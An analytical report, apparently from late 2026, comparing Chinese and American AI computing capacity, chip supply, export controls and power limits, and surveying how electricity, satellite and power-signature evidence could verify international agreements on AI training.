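It is getting harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips overseas. In August 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, an American agency began mapping how these companies rent the chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls such access a loophole in the export controls. By November, Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that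 month, Asian data centers were looking for American customers and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 was falling, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The falling price suggests that demand from China was important to these data centers.

Smuggled chips may be in buildings that analysts have already counted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Satellite images cannot show which chips are in a rack. If the 221 MW at VNET's Ulanqab campus powered Nvidia B300s instead of Huawei chips, the campus would have about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the published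 estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. It tends to miss sites below 100 MW, and some of Amazon's standard buildings can be hard to identify because they hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious outdoor cooling equipment. After a broad search of Chinese hubs, Cottier and Bye concluded that only VNET's campus and another Huawei site, in Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The three Chinese sites in the table together hold about 236,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the national stock at the end of 2025. Most Chinese AI chips are therefore at sites that Epoch AI has not described in detail, probably spread across many smaller ones.

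That would not matter much for serving users, but it makes training a single very large model harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected from past training runs that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. China's entire stock at the end of 2025 was smaller.

Satellite images and sales records do not show how much of a site's capacity is used for training. Colossus 2 has three users, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business, and each may divide its share between training, experiments and serving customers. Huawei equips Horinger with servers for both training and inference and probably rents them to many clients. The fourteenfold gap is therefore in total capacity, and the largest training run at either site could use only a small part of that site's total. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs, the size of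 the smallest one Z.ai reportedly operates, draws only about 15 MW, so its cooling would not distinguish it from an ordinary data center.

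## Forecasts of when power or chips will be the limit

Colossus 2 had its cooling in place before its turbines could run, while finished buildings at Horinger stood idle, probably for lack of chips. The same comparison works for whole countries. A country can add only as much AI computing as it has chips for, and only as much as it can power:

New computing = the smaller of (new chips) and (spare power ÷ site power per H100-equivalent)

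### Which limit binds in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. It also estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing, so all Chinese chipmakers together should produce about 1.1 million. If two-thirds of Nvidia's output goes to American sites, a rough assumption, the United States gains about 15 million. The power figures below use the computing per megawatt at Horinger and Colossus 2, with a PUE of 1.3. Spare power is firm capacity above a 15% reserve margin, as estimated in the section on grid statistics.

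| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New chips in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 1.1 million | 15 million |
| Site power per H100-equivalent | 2,700 W | 1,100 W |
| Power the new chips need | 3 GW | 17 GW |
| Spare power | 130 GW | 30 GW |
| New chips the spare power could run | 49 million | 27 million |

Chips are a tighter national limit than power in both China and the United States this year. China could power more than 40 times as many new chips as it makes. Even if only a tenth of its surplus power were near a finished substation, it could power four times as many. The United States has enough spare power for less than two more years of new chips at the 2026 rate. Google's and Amazon's own chips would use up that power sooner, while Nvidia's more efficient Rubin chips would make it last longer.

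A company that must wait years for a grid connection has already hit the power limit, even if the country as a whole has a surplus. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Power could become the national limit around 2028 if new plants only keep pace with other demand.

### How many chips China can make

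Huawei's output currently depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million would use a slower kind of memory that suits only part of the work of answering users, and the rest would rely on the stockpile or on smuggling.

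After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. In its main forecast, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT more than triples its HBM production between the end of 2026 and 2028, that Huawei gets about two-thirds of it, and that nobody smuggles any. Huawei would then produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

Even under more generous assumptions, Chinese chip output would remain well below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its 2028 output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents. A very fast expansion of Chinese memory factories could allow production of 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million in 2028.

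As memory becomes less scarce, weaker chips will hold Huawei back more. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, and should have 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its transistors are about half as dense as those Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It intends to use this in an AI chip from 2030 and to match the density of a far more advanced manufacturing process by 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips in 2028, with denser layers.

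Counting in H100-equivalents probably understates how useful Huawei's chips are for serving users, as it does for Nvidia's H20. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei may be further behind in training than the figures show because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

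Forecasters have underestimated how many AI chips Huawei would make. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 in 2025. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited a reported Huawei target of 400,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as its central case and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. McGuire's conclusion still holds, since even in the aggressive case Huawei's computing output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

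### Export controls in late 2026

American export controls are a large part of why China is short of memory and good chips. Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Controls by the United States and its allies also cover HBM and chipmaking machines, and TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

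The Trump administration loosened export limits on finished chips in December 2025, when it announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory bandwidth. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set up case-by-case licensing for chips below a performance limit. Applicants must certify, among other things, that the exports will not delay orders from American customers.

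The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licenses, approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would add about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. But the license entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Beijing has discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia chips.

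In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on chips outside China. BIS (2026) presented the change as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned.

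Access under existing arrangements must be licensed or end by 17 February 2027. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule delayed or cancelled, and that the firm expects that Chinese developers may train models in China and serve users from abroad.

Training that moves back to China will run on Chinese electricity, so the rule makes China's surplus power more useful. It also makes chips scarcer, because moving the Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Norway to China legally requires a license. SemiAnalysis also found that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. That is about 1.2 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip model, which is near or above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. Even that many chips would need only about 1% of China's spare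 power.

### Whether American companies can buy their way past the power limit

Forecasts of American demand have risen quickly. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* cites an IEA figure of 183 TWh for data centers in 2024 and a McKinsey forecast of over 600 TWh in 2030. That is an average increase of about 8 GW a year, less than half the rate Goldman Sachs expects between 2025 and 2027. Data centers do not run at full capacity, which explains only part of the difference. According to Interactive Brokers, Goldman Sachs's forecast that most regional grids will be short of spare capacity by 2030 uses conservative assumptions, and faster AI growth would worsen the shortage.

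Optimists reply that AI companies can afford almost any power price, as xAI showed with its turbines in Memphis. Companies could also avoid the queue for turbines by using solar panels and batteries. A site that draws 1 GW day and night needs about 4 GW of panels in a sunny state, plus 16 GWh of storage to get through the night. At roughly $1,200 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system would cost $8 billion, about a fifth of the cost of the site. The panels would cover about 80 square kilometers, and the site would still need gas or a grid connection for cloudy weeks.

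This argument applies better to one company than to the country. A company that outbids others for a turbine gets power sooner, but another buyer waits longer because turbine factories are already full. The national limit rises only when manufacturers add production lines, developers turn to other equipment, or data centers agree to use less power at peak hours. Solar panels and batteries are easier to get than large turbines, though most are made in China.

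### Earlier warnings

In early 2024 Musk predicted that by the following year there would be too little electricity to run all the AI chips. His own company then did much to disprove the forecast by running Colossus on rented turbines and building a much larger successor. Later warnings were similar but less exact. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy "in all forms" to win the race with China (Tian and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Gordon in March 2026 that the country had a "massive energy bottleneck".

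The warnings were largely right about the grid, as PJM's capacity shortfall and the long waits for connections show, but the largest training sites kept growing. The forecasters seem to have treated the wait for a grid connection as a limit on power itself, and to have underestimated what companies with expensive chips would pay to avoid the wait. This is a reason to give less weight to a forecast that growth will halt in 2028, though the workarounds are harder to repeat now that turbines are scarce.

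### Bernstein's path to parity

The best-known forecast in China's favor comes from the investment research firm Bernstein. AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* reports Bernstein's estimate that China has about 5 zettaFLOPS (5 × 10²¹ operations per second) of AI computing and the United States about 35. In 8-bit operations, the Chinese figure equals about 2.5 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2 million at the end of 2025.

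Bernstein thinks China could match American computing by 2035, or have more than three times as much if power shortages limit the United States. Its reasons are that China adds over 500 GW of generating capacity a year, could spend nearly $1 trillion on AI data centers, and could raise the efficiency of its chips from about 25% of the American level to over 50%. It names export controls as a major risk.

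China's computing would have to grow over 20% a year faster than America's to close a sevenfold gap by 2035. Epoch AI expects America's to grow faster until at least 2028, so China would have to do nearly all of its catching up in the seven years after that, at a faster rate. The spending also looks low if $1 trillion is the total, because at American prices that would buy about 26 GW, less than Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to add in two years. Less than a quarter of the 500 GW of installed capacity is firm.

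Bernstein is more cautious about the shorter term. It says China has lagged in bringing computing online, and expects Chinese companies to spend $147 billion on AI in 2027, less than Amazon alone, according to Reuters. That would pay for about 4 GW of computing capacity at American prices. Money could be a third limit. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan lists lack of capital, export controls and weak domestic chips as reasons Chinese developers are short of computing. McGuire, however, argues that spending is low mainly because the companies cannot buy enough chips.

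Chinese officials and state media start from a much smaller gap between China and the United States. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China at 21% of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 46%, and expects China to reach 30% by 2030. Those shares probably include ordinary servers, so they are a poor measure of training capacity.

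### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Most of the disagreement is about Chinese chip output. Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030 depend on memory factories that do not exist yet, and Huawei has beaten earlier forecasts. Huawei also has domestic competitors. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips from the computer maker Sugon began running in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026. But even if Chinese output in 2028 were ten times Epoch AI's main forecast, it would still be only about a tenth of Nvidia's.

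Efficiency gains help whichever country is short of power. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, which would cut site power from 1,100 to about 200 watts per H100-equivalent. Supermicro's designs for Rubin data centers suggest a figure closer to 450 watts. In either case, the United States could run far more chips on the same electricity in 2028 than it can today. China gains less for now because it already has more power than its chips can use.

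American construction speed matters most after 2027, and the evidence on it is mixed. The richest companies are building their sites faster, but everyone else is waiting longer for grid connections. American companies can make up for some of the delay by building in the Emirates or Scandinavia on other countries' grids, while the November rule makes foreign sites harder for Chinese companies to use. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale without a coalition of allies.

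### When planned power would be decisive

In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese chipmakers, Huawei makes 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At Horinger's efficiency, that one year's chips would need about 49 GW, more than a third of China's present surplus, and China's planners would then need to keep building firm capacity. But those chips would outnumber America's only if the United States were adding less than 4 to 8 GW a year for AI, depending on which Rubin figure is right, which is under half the growth Goldman Sachs expects for data centers now. Planned power would therefore decide the race only if Chinese chipmaking went very well and American construction also went very badly.

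Washington could bring that point much closer by letting companies sell China the chips. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing in one year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell would need about 5.6 GW if all were H200s. At its 2025 pace, China adds that much firm capacity in 17 days. An American developer would wait years for that much grid power.

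## Electricity and heat as evidence in checking AI agreements

Electricity use might reveal who is training frontier models, even where electricity supply does not limit who can train them. Rival governments would probably agree to limit or report large training runs only if each could check on the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of large computing sites are accurate and permitted, and that there are no large undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers. Electricity can help mainly with finding undeclared uses, because a large site needs a lot of power, turns nearly all of it into heat, and needs outdoor equipment to handle both.

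How much electricity and heat help as evidence depends on where an agreement sets its limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them cap the computation for a single model, at 10²⁴ operations in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

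These ceilings convert into megawatts with a few assumptions. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If it sustains 40% of that for 100 days, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

The chips draw 44 MW at 1,530 watts of site power each. The last column of the table uses 450 watts per H100-equivalent, the figure that Supermicro's designs suggest for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

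| Ceiling (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Site power with H100s | Site power with Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1.3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 44 MW | 13 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 440 MW | 130 MW |

A site that breaks a training limit of 10²⁷ operations uses enough power to be easy to detect, but one that breaks a limit of 10²⁴ uses only about as much as a hotel. More efficient chips have cut the power needed to reach each limit by about 70% in four years, and spreading the same computation over twice the time halves the power needed.

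### Meters, bills and connection records

A utility knows how much power each customer draws, and a data center stands out because it draws a lot at every hour of the day. This evidence costs little to collect, but it depends on the cooperation of the utility or its government. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a steady load of 10 MW, about 10,000 H100s, is visible in utility records but that many other sites have similar loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and the largest draws up to 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. A 1 MW site looks like a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100 kW site looks like any of millions of ordinary businesses.

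Hourly electricity readings give a weak hint about what a data center is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a nearly constant load that lasts from days to months, while the load from serving users varies randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study that found about 3% spare power capacity in servers that train models and 21% in servers that answer users. A site that stays close to its maximum load for three months is therefore more likely to be training, though it could also be mining cryptocurrency.

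Energy use is hard to convert into an amount of computation because the energy that one operation takes varies, so the same total can correspond to very different amounts of work. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, thought that a reasonable approximation should be possible if inspectors could measure a site's energy accurately. Later measurements on Nvidia A100 chips make this look optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that in the worst case a perfect power reading could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The uncertainty fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work and measure it. Total energy is therefore a useful check mainly on operators who already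 accept that kind of access.

Grid connection records appear earlier than any other evidence, often years before a site opens. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists connection requests and unusual rises in electricity use among the signals to watch, and names American regulators' databases as places to find them. These records can mislead, because many requests are for projects that will never be built, and a site with its own generators may barely appear. For example, Colossus's grid connection in its first summer would have suggested a cluster a fraction of its real size.

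### Energy reports that governments already require

The European Union already requires data centers to file annual reports if their computing equipment has a power demand of 500 kilowatts or more (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024, *AI, Climate, and Regulation*). That much power can run only about 390 H100s, so the rule covers sites far smaller than satellite analysts can identify. Operators report energy, water and renewable power, among other things. They normally measure the computing equipment's energy at the backup battery system that feeds the servers. An official study rejected measuring closer to the chips because landlords have no access to their tenants' machines.

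Germany's law applies to data centers of 300 kilowatts or more and requires them to tell each customer every year how much energy that customer's equipment used. Of these rules, it comes closest to identifying who is computing. In the United States, a 2024 Senate bill proposed a voluntary reporting system but had not come to a vote by October of that year. China's planned national platform for monitoring computing capacity could collect similar figures.

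Lawmakers wrote the European rules to save energy, which limits their use for checking AI agreements. A yearly total does not show how much of the energy went to training rather than serving users, operators supply the figures themselves, and the European Commission publishes only aggregates. But the rules already give governments a list of sites, set a standard place for the meter and require operators to report from it. An agreement could build on this by requiring more frequent readings and letting inspectors test them.

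### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can photograph a country's data centers without its cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that the features analysts look for, such as substations and cooling towers, are recognizable at a resolution of 50 centimeters. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Photographing all of China once at the lowest price would cost about $144 million, which a government could afford but a research group could not.

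Power lines also help locate large data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that even public images show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as large data centers. According to the draft, it is unlikely that any large data center now runs on buried lines.

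Satellite images are not reliable for finding data centers smaller than roughly 10 MW. A 10 MW site fits on about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hotel, and a 100 kW site fits in a shipping container. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The sample is small, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

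Above 10 MW, the difficulty is measuring a site's computing. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images are a poor guide to the number of chips, their type and their power use. Epoch AI's cooling model has since answered part of that objection by usually estimating a site's power to within a factor of 1.4, as in the estimate for Horinger. The chips must still mostly be inferred, and so must the user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a precise-looking power estimate of 237 MW but lists the site's user as Google DeepMind, marked "speculative".

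Heat can show whether a finished building is running. The Pulitzer Center published an analysis of 25 years of satellite images in which a data center in Pando, Uruguay, appears as an island of heat. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50 MW unit at a data center in Vineland, which had a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were in place and uniformly cold, so the unit was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but a cold roof is fairly strong evidence that a unit is off. A warm roof is weak evidence of how much power the unit is using, because roof temperature also depends on the weather and the type of cooling. Drones also need permission to fly, which a government breaking an agreement would refuse.

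Arms control offers a precedent for checking AI agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear programs and to plan inspections. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the START nuclear treaties that barred parties from interfering with each other's monitoring.

### Telling training from serving users

Training causes regular swings in power use that an electricity meter can detect. All the chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. Power drops by around 30% during each pause, so when one run dominates a site, the site's total demand rises and falls with it. Serving users does not produce this pattern because requests arrive at random and their mix changes constantly.

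*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. The detector cuts five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and searches for one strong frequency that changes only slowly from frame to frame. It has to track the frequency because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The tracking detector caught at least 96% at every level of drift, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows.

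The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. Ordinary utility meters are too slow because they typically record every 15 minutes or every hour, but a suitable meter is not unusual equipment and could go on the cable that feeds the site.

These results come from simulated power data, because companies do not publish measurements of whole sites. The model of training follows published measurements, but the researchers made their own model of serving users and have not checked it against real power traces. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, also produces a regular power pattern. Equipment that smooths a site's demand to help the grid, as Microsoft's does near Atlanta, would weaken the signal unless inspectors could put their meter between the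 equipment and the chips.

Experiments on real hardware have so far used single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained 17 language models, ran them, or did 25 other kinds of work. When tested on models it had not seen before, a classifier sorted the traces into training, running, or other work with 97% accuracy. Training was recognizable mainly from the brief step in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

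*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a probe on the same type of chip for a narrower purpose. The inspector compares the chip's current with earlier recordings of permitted work to check whether the current matches the operator's declaration, not to determine whether the chip is training.

Both approaches work less well when an operator tries to defeat them, though evasion slows training or requires more computation. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, a classifier that had not been trained on the method of disguise detected 48 to 88% of training, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. Disguise reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. In the simulated sites, the most successful method escaped a full day of monitoring 13% of the time and needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The 93% figure comes from a very small model, and nobody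 knows whether it holds at frontier scale.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged it difficult to classify chip activity from power use when a determined state is trying to evade detection. The 2026 results are better than that judgment implied, but they don't overturn it. They also depend on tamper-resistant sensors that the inspector owns, placed inside or next to the building. A government could order this in its own country but would need a treaty to do it abroad.

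### A screening example

Suppose inspectors want to find one undeclared training site above 100 MW. SemiAnalysis's regional totals add up to about 109 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2026. If half of that is at sites above 100 MW, and these average 200 MW, there are about 270 of them. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines average 75 MW, so at most 102 of them can be above 100 MW. Including mines in other countries and heavy industry, a plausible guess is that 330 other steady loads are above 100 MW, which makes about 600 sites in all. If a third of the data centers mainly hold AI chips, about 510 of the 600 sites are not mainly for AI.

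Suppose a remote test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of other sites. If it is applied to all 600 sites, inspectors will visit about 30 compliant sites and probably the violator. If they first use satellite images to rule out every site that is not a data center, they will make about 13 wasted visits. If they already know which 90 sites hold AI chips, they will make four or five. All of these numbers are manageable. Lowering the size limit would quickly increase the burden even if the test stayed equally accurate, and it would become less accurate.

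| Smallest site checked | Data centers worldwide | Wasted inspections at 5% false alarms | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | About 270 | 13 | 3 |
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 17 to 66 | 3 to 13 |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 500 to 1,500 | 100 to 300 |

The counts for the two smaller sizes are 2023 estimates by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The 10 MW count is probably too low, since it leaves out many corporate and Chinese sites.

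Continuous monitoring has a similar problem because it repeats the test many times a day. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, and 90 such sites about 260. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the evidence from many windows before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, their combined test raised three false alarms. At that rate, 90 sites with a fresh test each day would produce about 50 a year. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster at a few sites with unusual but permitted work, and inspectors who had visited once would know what to expect the next time.

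### Chip records and inspections

The example shows how much easier the search becomes when inspectors know where the AI chips are. Baker and colleagues recommend accounting for chips instead of electricity because electricity has so many other uses. Power meters and similar sensors are one of their six layers of verification. The others are security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They expect that states could eventually rely on several layers at once, but much of the hardware has not been built yet.

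Chip records can start from a short list of manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing partly on a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on computing power and governance, point out that TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and that three companies make the memory those chips need. Sales data already link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think others can be traced too, which leaves something like a million unaccounted for. If these were H100s, they would fill ten clusters of 100,000 chips and draw about 1.5 GW. Records also miss smuggled chips. Images and meters are most useful for finding the chips that records miss, because smuggled chips need as much power and cooling as legal ones.

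Chip records matter more as training spreads across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch all of them. A site with 5,000 H100s draws less than 8 MW, which makes it too small for satellite analysts to identify reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as its ceiling falls, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites are less likely to fail. They cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents even now, although concealing one at the upper end would be difficult.

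*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the billing and technical data cloud companies already keep would probably show whether a customer is training a model and how much computing it has used. That would fill a gap in Epoch AI's work, because even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A company that uses its own data centers keeps the records of its own use, so its figures need an outside check.

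Inspections need the least new technology but the most political agreement. Scher and Thiergart describe a basic version that could begin immediately, in which inspectors visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A visit can also settle questions that no remote method can. Estimates of computing capacity at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus depend on which chips analysts assume it uses, but an inspector could read the model number off a server.

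## Limiting AI training through control of electricity

Cutting off the power is an obvious way to stop a forbidden training run once inspectors find it. Every government already influences who may build a large site, who may connect it to the grid and who loses supply in a shortage. Few of these powers were designed with AI in mind, and in most countries no single body holds all of them.

| Instrument | United States | China | Europe |
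|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval | Towns and counties (zoning), states (environmental permits) | NDRC and provincial governments | Municipalities, and national governments for some very large sites |
| Grid connection | Utilities, under state and FERC rules | State-owned grid companies | Grid operators, under national regulators and EU law |
| Conditions on a connection | State legislatures and commissions; grid operators, with FERC's approval | NDRC and NEA | National regulators |
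| Electricity prices | State commissions (retail), FERC (wholesale) | NDRC and provincial governments | Mostly markets; regulators set network charges |
| Emergency cut-off | Utilities and grid operators, sometimes on the Energy Department's orders | Local governments and grid companies | Grid operators |
| Public ownership of supply | TVA and city utilities | State firms own the grid and most large plants | Varies; the French and Irish states own their main utilities |

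Nearly every body in the Chinese column answers to Beijing or to a province. In the United States, a national limit on electricity for AI training would need an act of Congress or the cooperation of dozens of state and regional bodies. The White House faced this problem in early 2026, when it drafted a compact under which AI companies would pay for all the new generation they need and accept power cuts in emergencies. *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026) reported that utilities, state regulators and grid operators would have to write rules or contracts before parts of the compact could work. EU law lists the grounds on which a grid operator may refuse a connection, and a customer's plan to train an AI model is unlikely to be among them.

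### Which instruments can single out AI training

Officials can approve or reject a project based on its purpose. Malaysia does this in AI's favor. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament in February 2026 that the government had stopped applications for data centers unrelated to AI or advanced technology, according to The Star's *Only data centres that benefit Malaysia allowed to set up shop* (2026). A government could instead reject data centers meant for AI training, but an applicant can describe a training site as a cloud site, and a site's use can change after approval.

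A size threshold is harder to evade but less precise. By the rough count in the previous section, only a third of data centers above 100 MW mainly hold AI chips, and many of those both train models and serve users.

Attaching conditions to grid connections looks more promising. A utility could require a large customer to list its chips, name its main tenants and accept a meter that records power use often enough to show the pattern of a training run. It could reduce supply to a customer that broke these terms. American data center companies have resisted much milder conditions. In October 2025, after the companies objected, PJM dropped a plan to make some new loads accept interruptions, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Standby, or Stand Firm?*.

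Electricity prices can depend on which chips a data center uses, as Chinese discounts for data centers with domestic chips show, but they are a weak deterrent. A 1 GW site costs about $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years. Electricity would have to cost about 87 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly ten times the American price used earlier, for the annual power bill to match that. Prices probably matter more when a company is choosing between countries. OpenAI paused a British data center project in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to the think tank interface.

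An annual limit on electricity sales would affect all data centers alike. AI Now Institute's *Protect Grid Stability* proposes such limits, such as a 25% cap on data centers' share of a power provider's sales in Maine. Even in a small state, a cap like this could leave room for a frontier cluster. Maine uses roughly 12 TWh a year, and a quarter of that would supply a constant load of about 340 MW, more than Colossus needed in March 2025.

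An emergency power cut-off is the fastest electricity control and can stop training at a single site. But engineers can resume the run from a saved copy of the model anywhere they have enough chips, so a cut-off limits training for long only if the operator has no other site to use.

### China's removal of cryptocurrency miners

China has already tried to remove one category of computing, Bitcoin mining, from its grid. Bitcoin miners are machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle for a reward, and their combined speed is called the hashrate. China had three-quarters of the world's hashrate in September 2019, but its share fell over the next two years. In 2021 the Financial Stability and Development Committee, a high-level government body, banned mining, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. That June, officials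 in Sichuan, a province with abundant hydropower, told power companies to stop supplying 26 mining projects.

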